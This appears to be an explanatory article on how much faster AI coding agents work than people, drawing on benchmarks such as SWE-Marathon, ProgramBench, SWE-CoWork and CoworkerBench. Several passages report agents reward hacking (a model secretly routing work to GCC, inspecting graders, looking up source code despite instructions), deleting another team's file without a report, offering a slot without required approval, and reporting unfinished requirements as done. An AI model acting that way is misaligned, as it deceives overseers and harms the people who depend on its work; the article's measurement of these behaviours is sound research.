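A single pair of times has no such protection, so any error in the human time changes the speedup by the same factor. The speedup is 60 if the human time is twenty hours, 30 if it is ten, and 120 if it is forty. An error of 2.3 times in either direction gives a range of 26 to 138.

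Even with these errors, the agent was almost certainly faster than the person. The run speedup would fall to 1 only if the true human time were twenty minutes instead of twenty hours, a 60-fold error. No single error above is that large, although a fourfold overestimate combined with the 18-fold gap between a contractor and a maintainer would be enough. Comparisons between agents on the same task also hold, because the human time cancels out. An agent that takes twenty minutes is twice as fast as one that takes forty. But if two reports give speedups of 30 and 60 for different tasks, a twofold error in either human time could account for the whole difference.

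Overestimating the human hours can more easily erase the delivered speedup, because it is much closer to 1. In the earlier example, the whole job took four hours with the agent, so the delivered speedup was 5. If a human would actually need ten hours rather than twenty, the delivered speedup is 2.5. If a maintainer would otherwise have done the work in four hours, a fifth of the original estimate, the agent saves no time.

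## What determines how long the model takes

The run time of a single attempt is roughly

run time = N / v + W

Here N is the number of tokens the model generates, v is the number it generates per second, and W is the time it waits for tools such as builds, tests and experiments. N includes the reasoning the model writes before acting. If an attempt fails and the agent starts again, the total time includes both attempts.

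### A twenty-minute run in parts

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. An average step of the agent's loop took 11.5 seconds of generation and 16.8 seconds of tool use. At that pace, a twenty-minute run has about 42 steps, with about 8 minutes of generation and 12 minutes of tool use.

The models generated about 520 tokens per step, so the whole run would produce about 22,000 tokens at 45 per second. The logs end in June 2026, but that speed is still realistic. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives 45 to 49 tokens per second for a model that OpenAI released in September.

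A few slow tool calls account for most of the waiting. In half of the steps, tools took a tenth of a second or less, while the 4% of tool calls that lasted over a minute took up 85% of all tool time. In our twenty-minute run, two of the roughly 50 tool calls would take up ten of the twelve minutes spent on tools. The table compares this run with twenty hours of human time, changing one part of the run at a time.

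| Change | Generation | Tools | Run time | Run speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 min | 12 min | 20 min | 60 |
| Generation 2.5 times as fast | 3.2 min | 12 min | 15.2 min | 79 |
| Instant generation | 0 min | 12 min | 12 min | 100 |
| Half as much text, same tool calls | 4 min | 12 min | 16 min | 75 |
| No slow tool calls | 8 min | 2 min | 10 min | 120 |
| Slow tool calls take twice as long | 8 min | 22 min | 30 min | 40 |
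| A second full attempt | 16 min | 24 min | 40 min | 30 |

Removing the two slow calls would save more time than making the model infinitely fast, but the balance is different for other kinds of work. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, tools took on average 20% of active time with one model and 35% with another, and anywhere from 0 to 86% on individual tasks. In those runs, a faster model would usually have helped more than faster tests.

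The amount of text a model writes depends partly on its effort level, a setting on many models that controls how much they reason. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks and scored 57. At high effort, two levels down, it took 8.0 minutes and scored 55. At low effort, it took 3.1 minutes and scored 43.

### Why agents are faster than people

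Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. METR attributes this mainly to agents taking fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less. In the reverse-engineering comparison, for example, measurements showed that analysts kept returning to functions they had already read, while agents rarely did. The other reason METR gives is that many agents write code much faster than people.

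The example run suggests that writing speed matters but can't fully explain a sixtyfold speedup. At three quarters of a word per token, 22,000 tokens are about 16,500 words. Someone typing 60 words a minute would need just over four and a half hours to type that much, and wouldn't type out most of the reasoning. The rest of the twenty hours would have to be spent reading, thinking, looking things up, trying things that don't work, and waiting.

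Neither of METR's reasons shortens the wait for builds and tests. A ten-minute test suite takes ten minutes whether a person or an agent starts it. If two of the person's twenty hours go on builds and tests that the agent must also run, one after another, the agent needs at least two hours and the speedup can't exceed tenfold. A sixtyfold speedup is possible only if this waiting totals less than twenty minutes.

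METR does not publish exact run times because they vary between providers and setups, and the variation can be large. Artificial Analysis has also listed GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens per second at maximum effort, compared with 45 on the page above. In *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), six agents that all used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had median run times between 7.3 and 31.7 minutes on the same tasks, and the slowest agent was not the most accurate.

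How long the model takes also depends on the computer that runs the tools. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build mobile apps, notes that run times can change with the hardware and the load on the build server, so it compares times only within one environment. It also warns that a run that fails early can look fast because it does less work.

### What makes a run long

Some jobs can't go faster however good the model is. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) had agents build systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. Three of the four models spent 60 to 77% of the build time on testing, which included waiting for evaluation jobs, and less than 10% on coding. Similarly, an agent that has to train a model for an hour to test an idea must wait that hour.

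Checking the work also takes a minimum amount of time. When *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave coding agents 60 seconds to write software tests, the average pass rate was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. Pass rates rose sharply with longer limits, because the agents often needed more than a minute to write, run and repair a test.

Beyond that minimum, more time may not help. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find a specialist scientific model and use it correctly. Extra time improved results only when the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. Information had a larger effect than the time limit or model size. The researchers ran every setup five times, and in 42% of setups only some runs finished. They used open Qwen3.5 models, so stronger models might finish more consistently.

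Agents can also get stuck. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of program repair, describes agents that run the tests repeatedly without making real progress. Each repeat adds waiting time and gives the model more test output to read. A run can therefore be long because the task is large or because the agent is repeating work without progress. The 19-day MirrorCode run was on a benchmark of very large tasks.

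BIABench shows that longer runs are not necessarily better. Its 16 tasks come from published biological studies. An agent receives the raw microscope images and a biologist's request, and has to produce measurements, which a program scores from 0 to 1 against known correct results. Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10 minutes. The low-scoring runs were slower for all six agents.

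Slower runs probably score lower because some tasks are both slow and hard, not because taking longer makes an agent worse. Pan and colleagues found no consistent relation between run time and score among runs of the same task. On one slow, hard task, which involved measuring tiny spots in 3D images, the agents' median times ranged from 19 to 120 minutes and none had an average score above 0.05. When an agent's three runs of a task had clearly different scores, the longest run scored best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly less than the one in three expected by chance.

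### Parallel agents and faster serving

Several agents can work at once if the job divides into independent parts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, but gives no run times for such teams. The possible speedup depends on how much of the work can be split. If half of the twenty-minute run must happen in order and ten agents share the other half equally, the run takes 11 minutes, plus coordination time. Even a thousand agents couldn't get it below 10 minutes. Agents that all face the same obstacle may not help each other, as happened with the C compiler when sixteen agents were stuck on one bug.

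Parallel agents can also make separate attempts at the same task. In BIABench, five of the six agents had average scores within 0.04 of one another when only the best of three attempts counted, while their worst attempts differed by 0.18. At Claude Code's median of 11.4 minutes, three attempts would take about 34 minutes one after another, but only as long as the slowest one if run together. But Pan and colleagues could pick out the best attempt because they had the correct results. Without those, a user would have no good way to choose among the three answers, since neither the run time nor an AI judge's rating of the method was a reliable guide.

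Faster serving shortens only the time the model spends generating tokens, so the saving depends on how much of the run is generation. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 4.3 minutes, of which 1.7 were generation, so a 2.5-fold increase in generation speed would save about one minute.

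Runs that generate more text gain more from fast mode. Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, generates 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In one of the BIABench setups, its median run took 22 minutes and produced about 45,000 tokens, which would take about 14 minutes to generate at that speed. With fast mode, which is also about 2.5 times as fast for this model, the whole run would take between 13 and 14 minutes, making it about 1.6 times as fast.

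Changes to the model and its scaffold can shorten both parts. In OpenAI's simulation of run times on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% against 65.7%. On another test of computer use, Astra with an updated version of Codex completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol with the existing version.

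### Whether agents can predict and control their run time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how long a run will take. It used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to software projects and automated research. The three agents were Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum effort.

Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Most forecasts were too high, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. With an error of Astra's size, a task forecast to take 20 minutes could take 7 minutes or 58.

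Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents to work on each task for a set time. Each task had three requested times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest, and the requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours across all tasks. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the request was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work, where its run time followed the request more closely. On a smaller set of tasks, they swapped the scaffolds, running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained, so it comes mainly from the models.

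An agent can keep to the requested time without using all of it productively. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to have finished and then ran a command that only waited. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. The score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest for nearly two thirds of the tasks, and it rose for only about a quarter. Some of those gains were large. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

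Agents did much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken, but mainly because they could read the times in their own logs. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with the logs intact and 5.38 once the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues.

Recorded times from similar tasks on the same setup are therefore likely to be a better guide for planning than the agent's forecast. Enforcing a firm deadline requires a timer outside the agent, since even Astra missed the requested time by more than 5% in over a third of its runs. Extra time usually didn't raise the score, so giving an agent an hour instead of twenty minutes will probably produce the same result on most tasks.

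## Why tasks with a clear specification and a quick check compress most

Extra time helps an agent more if it can find its own mistakes. To do that, it needs a clear specification (a full description of what the finished software must do) and a fast automatic check. Exploiting a security flaw is a good example, because the attack either works or doesn't. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) plots how many such attacks a model completes against the length of its runs. The number kept rising for hours, and each doubling of the time added roughly the same amount.

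### The test-and-repair loop

An agent with an automatic check starts with tests that it is given or writes from the specification. It then edits the code and reruns the tests until they all pass or it stops for another reason.

Suppose a company has lost the source code of a small command-line program. The program reads a table from a text file, groups the rows and prints totals, with a few dozen options for sorting and formatting. A programmer would need about twenty hours to write a replacement. An agent gets the documentation and the old program, which it can run but not open.

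In about three minutes, the agent reads the documentation, runs the old program on 300 inputs of its own and saves the outputs. It now has 300 tests, because the new program should print the same thing as the old one for the same input. Then it writes a first version of 1,500 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is 15,000 tokens, which take about five and a half minutes at 45 tokens per second.

Suppose 210 of the 300 tests pass. In one failure, the old program printed 12.50 and the new one printed 12.5. The agent changes the function that formats numbers and runs the tests again, and 40 more pass. Some of the remaining totals differ in the last digit, so the agent guesses that the old program always rounds halves up. With that change, eight more tests pass but five that used to pass now fail. The agent undoes the change, having lost about a minute, and tries the old program on a few numbers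 that end in a half. The old program rounds them to the nearest even digit, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4.

If each round takes 45 seconds, fifteen rounds take about 11 minutes and the whole run takes about 20 minutes, for a run speedup of 60. A programmer could use the same loop but would need much longer in each round to read the failure, find the right function and write the change.

If the test suite took ten minutes to run, fifteen rounds would add two and a half hours of waiting for both the agent and the programmer, and the speedup would drop to about 8 times.

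In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) turned 200 real programs, from small tools to the PHP interpreter, into tasks of this kind. The setup resembles MirrorCode's, except that all the tests are hidden. The median program has 770 tests. An audit found no test that used an undocumented option, so an agent can still discover what it needs by running the original. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. In November, Cognition listed scores of 66 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 65 for Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark, though it may have used a more lenient measure than passing every test.

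A much larger project can use the same loop. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 tasks, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites. In a talk on the benchmark, Desai (2026) showed a nine-hour attempt at this task by an agent running GLM 5.2. The first full test run passed 0 of 325 tests. The agent then spent several hours and more than 800 steps working through the framework's functions, with long stretches of editing, building, testing and debugging.

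### Why mistakes cost minutes

Without a check, mistakes accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose a test catches every mistake immediately and the agent repeats each failed step until it gets it right. The job always succeeds, and it takes about 105 attempts in total (100 ÷ 0.95) instead of 100. The error rate that made failure almost certain without the test now adds about 5% to the run time.

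The chance of a flawless result depends heavily on the share of mistakes the tests miss. If they miss one in a hundred, the chance is about 95%. It falls to 59% if they miss one in ten, and to 7% if they miss half. This calculation simplifies how mistakes happen, because an agent that gets a step wrong once may well get it wrong again, and fixing one part can break another. But it explains how an agent with ordinary reliability at each step can finish a very long job, and why weak tests can undo that advantage.

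### Greenblatt's account

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI had become far better at such software engineering (SWE) tasks than at other programming. The tasks in question are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on them was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, having previously expected a factor of about 4, and thought that a factor well above 100 was plausible.

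Greenblatt estimated the 50% horizon of the public models of March 2026 at between a month and several years of human work, assuming a good scaffold and a budget about equal to the cost of a person doing the same job. The estimate is Greenblatt's judgement, based on demonstrations such as the C compiler and on Greenblatt's own trials, whereas METR's figures come from a curve fitted to hundreds of tasks.

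For the end of 2026, Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days than to months. If the 50% horizon were a working year of 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon were a 40-hour week, the first would be 50 times as long as the second. As in METR's results for GPT-5, success depends mostly on the task, so a twenty-hour task could be one hundredth of a model's 50% horizon and still carry a real risk of failure.

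Greenblatt argues that these tasks compress most because quick automatic checks help both during training and while the model works. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. A quick automatic check can score many attempts. The trained model can then use the same kind of check to correct its work. It can also improve the tests as it goes, or several agents can write separate sets of tests so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't spoil the whole project.

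For some tasks, a company can use correct answers it holds to score the model in training, but the agent has no good way to check its own work during a run. Greenblatt's impression is that AI does much worse on these tasks than on tasks the agent can check itself, and only somewhat better than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If that is right, most of the advantage of easily checked tasks comes from checking during the run.

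### Greenblatt's trials

Greenblatt also tried an agent scaffold on two programming projects that would each take people 3 to 30 working years. Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to build, what to measure and which infrastructure to use, and could reuse much of it for other tasks. The agents then worked almost entirely on their own and completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

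In one project, the agents' program beat or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it was worse in others and had bugs and missing features. The program in the other project looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. The agents often chose poor priorities and tended to decide they were finished before trying anything difficult. Greenblatt had to remind them to keep going and to tidy the code, which was already in their instructions.

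These trials support the claim that agents can make months of progress on a checkable project, but they provide little evidence about speed. Greenblatt did not name the projects or give run times, so nobody else can calculate a run speedup or check the estimate of 3 to 12 months.

The code quality was low, though Greenblatt has since found methods that would probably have made most of it acceptable. Working towards tests is likely to produce poor code, because a program can pass them all and still be hard for people to read or change. Yang and colleagues found that models rebuilding programs tended to put everything into one large file, with longer functions than human programmers write.

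Scores also depend heavily on whether a test grades quality. Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also counts code quality and design. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had a basic rate of 56.8% but a tasteful rate of only 15.9% (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5%, but a higher tasteful rate, 29.1%. On a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which hosts the benchmark, four models are tied for the best tasteful rate at 34.7%.

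### Easy to check or easy to split

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered another explanation, that these tasks are easy to split up and delegate. If a project has a complete set of tests and a working original, a programmer who has never seen it could pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing piece and use the other tests to avoid breaking anything. Another newcomer could take over a few days later and do the same. A large team could finish the project this way even if no one on it understood the whole.

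On this view, the project's length overstates its difficulty. The commenter proposed measuring how long each person in such a relay would have to stay for the team to succeed, and guessed that for Greenblatt's examples it might be a few days or a week rather than months or a year. The commenter would also expect such a team to write poor code and make many mistakes wherever the tests had gaps, roughly as agents do.

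Greenblatt, whose own scaffold mostly works by splitting tasks, broadly agreed and accepted that the horizon might be only a few days by this measure. But he added that agents may become unusually good at working on split tasks, because they can quickly take in another agent's notes.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If checking explains the speedup, agents should also do well on a single problem that nobody can divide, as long as it has a quick test. If splitting explains it, they should do much worse on that problem but fairly well on a large job with small independent parts and no automatic check, such as writing 500 separate help pages.

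Experiments could separate the effects of checking and splitting more directly. Researchers could give the same agent the same project with and without the tests and the original program, which would show how much checking during the run contributes. They could also have people build the project in a relay, replacing each person after a day or a week and recording the total hours. If the relay needed only slightly more hours than one person working alone, the project would be easy to split. Researchers could then measure how much splitting contributes by comparing agents' results on projects that are equally easy to check but need different amounts of extra time in a relay.

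Current evidence is only indirect. Desai and colleagues chose the SWE-Marathon tasks partly because they are hard to split into small separate jobs, though all have automatic checks. No combination of model and scaffold solved more than 30% of them in June 2026, while Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks at about the same time. The gap fits the splitting explanation, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty and time limits.

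In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a lead agent could hand parts of a ProgramBench task to worker agents. The teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer to finish. The most efficient use of workers was to explore the original program before writing any code. Teams that split only this stage scored as well as teams that split everything, at half the cost. Splitting the writing among more than four workers brought no further gain, because the lead had more separate files to fit together.

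Finding out what a program does therefore seems easier to divide among agents than writing it. But splitting the writing worked best on another benchmark, where agents receive an outline of the files and functions. So how well a task splits depends partly on whether someone has already divided it into parts.

Training also appears to matter. Cognition made two models, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1, by applying reinforcement learning to the same open model, Kimi K3. On a later version of SWE-Marathon, SWE-2 scored 32.5 and SWE-2.1 scored 54.9. The comparison shows that further training can greatly improve results on tasks that are hard to split, but not how much of the gain came from quick checks, because SWE-2.1 had a wider range of tasks, better training methods and longer training.

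### Which kinds of work fit

Ports, which move a program from one language to another, fit the loop well. The existing program specifies almost everything the new one should do, and a computer can compare their outputs. One SWE-Marathon task is to port a 70,000-line Java program for drawing networks to Rust, with about 560 tests that require byte-identical output. Such projects may still need an engineer. Cloudflare said an engineer directed the AI in its rebuild of Next.js (AI Engineer, 2026), although Desai described the rebuild as completely hands-off.

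Reimplementation is similar, except that the agent can't read the original code, so it has to discover the program's behaviour by experiment, as in the lost-program example. Greenblatt found agents especially good at making drop-in replacements for existing software.

Rebuilding a game's source code from the finished program can have an even stricter check. If the agent has the compiler the studio used, it can compile each rebuilt function and compare the result with the original machine code. The work also splits easily, because a game contains thousands of functions and the agent can match many of them one at a time.

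Optimising against a metric suits this kind of speedup when the metric is quick to measure and small changes can improve it. The agent keeps a change if the program runs faster and still gives the right answers. In one SWE-Marathon task, the agent must arrange the instructions for an invented processor so that a calculation finishes in fewer than 1,250 cycles, and eight further tests check that the answers are correct.

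Optimisation gets harder once the easy improvements are gone. In another trial, Greenblatt asked agents to improve an AI research result that people had already optimised heavily. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding and choosing good ideas, spent most of their time on small adjustments, and waited a long time for experiments to finish. A test can show that an idea has failed, but usually not which idea to try next, so the loop of trying and testing is poorly suited to work that needs new ideas.

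Greenblatt also considers concurrent systems and algorithm-heavy software harder to build step by step. In a concurrent system, several processes run at the same time, and some bugs appear only when events happen in a particular order. A test may pass a hundred times and then fail, and the agent may be unable to reproduce the failure. In algorithm-heavy software, the central method has to be right. If a route planner's method is far too slow for large maps, small repairs won't make it fast enough.

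Quick tests can only partly check software with a user interface, because its inner workings may pass them all while the screens are unusable. For SWE-Marathon's copies of products such as Slack, a separate agent opens the finished program in a browser, logs in, creates channels, posts messages and scores the result. This check is more realistic but slower.

### When the tests pass and the job isn't done

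One SWE-Marathon task is to write a C compiler in Rust. In an example that Desai showed, a Gemini model wrote a program that secretly passed the work to GCC, an existing compiler, so its output matched GCC's. With weaker checks, this would have looked like a nearly finished compiler, and dividing weeks of human work by the run time would have given a large speedup. SWE-Marathon's software recorded which other programs the compiler started, so the attempt scored zero.

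This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward without doing the intended work. Desai and colleagues looked for it in 1,300 runs, in which 13 combinations of model and scaffold each attempted the 20 tasks five times. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one suspicious step, such as examining the scoring software or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work that deliberately bypassed the check. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses found in the audit, so none counted as a success. Desai and colleagues regard the rates as minimums, because their audit could miss tricks that left no trace.

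GPT-5.5 cheated by submitting a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, while Opus 4.7 did so in only 0.5%.

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the best honest result at the time, 26%. The time limits were 2 to 10 hours, so any success was at least four times as fast as the estimated human time, but most attempts failed. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures. In 42%, the code didn't work, and in 31%, the agent ran out of time. Another 15% involved cheating, and in most of the rest the agent stopped too early. Nearly all the failures had signs of inadequate testing, so better tests might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work.

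An automatic check helps only while the agent learns something from each round. Some agents got stuck in the loop, including one that repeated the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's success rate was 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% in those with the most.

Scores have since risen sharply. In November 2026, Cognition listed 73.1 for Opus 5.5 and 68.8 for GPT-6.2 Sol on version 1.2 of SWE-Marathon. The benchmark has changed since June, so these scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier 26%. But Grok 4.7 scored only 7.9 on the new version, which suggests the tasks have not simply become easy.

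Cheating is easier to prevent when the agent has less access to the outside world. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20 to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of these models' tasks, so Yang and colleagues concluded that blocking internet access was safer than relying on detection.

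Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

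The low rates for OpenAI's newest models are encouraging, but they can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 26.0% on SWE-Marathon to measure progress, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Gray Swan also counts runs in which the agent oversteps its authority or reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build-file store shared by several teams. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run, even though the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

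## Work with scattered requirements or no automatic check

An agent that rebuilds an existing program can find out exactly what the program must do, needs to know almost nothing about the company behind it, and can have a computer check the result. Employees often have none of these advantages. Several people may each know only part of what a new feature should do, the code may follow rules that nobody wrote down, and the only way to judge the result may be to show it to the person who asked for it. In the second half of 2026, several research groups tested agents under such conditions.

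### Requirements in other people's heads

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives agents 101 programming assignments, each in a different real code repository. For each assignment, the agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs. The agent starts with a short handoff note. It has to gather the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, settle contradictions between them, write the code and pass tests it can't see.

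The assignments in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) are large. The agent has eight hours and a handoff note that averages a little over 200 words, while six colleagues hold the decisive requirements. The model solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

Two of the eleven models were far ahead of the rest. The table gives the share of new tests passed and the number of assignments completed. New tests are those that fail on the old code and should pass once the work is done.

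| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

An agent can pass 63% of the tests and complete under 8% of the assignments because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. When it handed over its work, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, about eight per assignment, and 255 (31%) failed their tests. If each of eight requirements independently had a 69% chance of being right, the chance of all eight being right would be 0.69⁸, or about 5%, which is close to the 6.9% of assignments that Opus completed.

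The scattered requirements explain only part of this. Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models then passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which took Astra to nearly 79%, but neither completed more assignments. If faults were spread at random, Astra should have completed roughly 27% of them. (Passing 63% of the tests and completing 8% of the assignments is consistent with five or six independent parts per assignment, and 0.79 to the power of 5.5 is 0.27.) With 101 assignments, chance could hide a small improvement but is unlikely to hide one that large. With thousands of lines to write, the agent apparently got something wrong in nearly every assignment, even with the complete requirements.

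Cornelißen reports that, among the failed tests the researchers could trace to a requirement, Opus 5.5 had identified the requirement in 56% of cases but implemented it incorrectly. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

Collecting the requirements was difficult too. In the earlier example of the lost program, the agent could try an input on the old program and see the answer at once, but here it has to ask a colleague, who may know only part of the answer or need more time. Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged less than one message to colleagues per assignment and learned about 2% of what they knew.

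A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues. A real colleague might instead remember the open question and send the answer in the afternoon, or might never reply. The results also lack a human comparison. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compares its own workplace benchmark with nine similar ones, including SWE-CoWork, and only its own reports how people score when they do the agent's job. Nobody knows how many of the 101 assignments a newly hired programmer would complete in eight hours, but it might be very few, given the size of the changes.

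### Knowledge that employees take for granted

METR's contractors were much slower than maintainers partly because they lacked context, and an agent also lacks context whenever it starts work on a company's private code.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on code the company licensed from real businesses. Neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet, so a model can't have learned them from there during training. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, and the agent has to follow each company's own conventions. The best combination of model and coding tool, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so another ten could give quite a different figure. It also doesn't separate failures caused by missing context from those caused by difficulty. Doing that would require giving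 the agent the same tasks with and without an experienced employee's notes.

Much of what an employee needs to know has nothing to do with code, such as who approves what, which promises to customers still stand, and when a request can wait. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties and also runs a project across several departments, including steps that only colleagues can complete, while new events keep arriving. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%.

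These scores are much higher than the 8% on SWE-CoWork, although both benchmarks require the agent to work through colleagues and meet an all-or-nothing standard. The workdays in ORGWorld don't require thousands of lines of code, and Wong also tested a stronger model. Working through colleagues therefore doesn't by itself keep an agent from finishing.

Barres and colleagues deliberately made the technical side of the work in CoworkerBench easy. An agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, and 566 checks across 100 tasks cover what it must or must not do. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical and 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion or fairness.

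One task puts the agent in charge of programming at a television station, where a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, followed the rule in one of three runs. In the other two it offered the slot without approval, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer.

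This kind of work has no equivalent of the test-and-repair loop in coding. A coding agent that breaks five tests can undo the edit and lose only a minute, but an agent can't undo an email that a customer has read, so it has to get it right the first time. At higher effort settings, where agents reason more, they failed 30% less often on checks that required them to act, but only 10% less often on checks that required them to hold back.

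Repeated attempts also helped less than they would have if the runs had been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of single runs, so three independent runs per task would have solved about 97% of the tasks at least once and 32% every time. It actually solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time, which means its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-5's were on METR's tasks. A user could get close to 84.0% by keeping whichever run passed a reliable test, but without such a test they would get 68.2% and wouldn't know which results had failed.

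Agents scored low on discretion, but so did the fifty-four professionals who did the same workdays. The average agent roughly matched them on discretion and beat them on everything else. The professionals were new to these simulated companies, so an experienced employee might do better than both them and the agents. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so the agents' pass rates are lower than they would be on an ordinary sample of office work.

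### Results that no test can score

One way to replace a missing test is to let a model judge the work. Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade finished runs without seeing the list of checks, and four of them missed more than half of the failed runs. An agent that relied on such a judge would accept most of its own bad work. Model judges became useful once they had the list, and the researchers used one to grade every run in the study against checks written in advance. Writing those checks took human work on every task, roughly the same work as writing a specification.

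METR has begun to test models on work whose requirements are hard even to list. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks and longer ones. On work that a computer can check, the length of task that leading models can complete kept growing in line with the older trend. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says this length doubles about every four months. That figure presumably describes recent models, because METR had earlier calculated 196 days for the whole period since GPT-2 in 2019.

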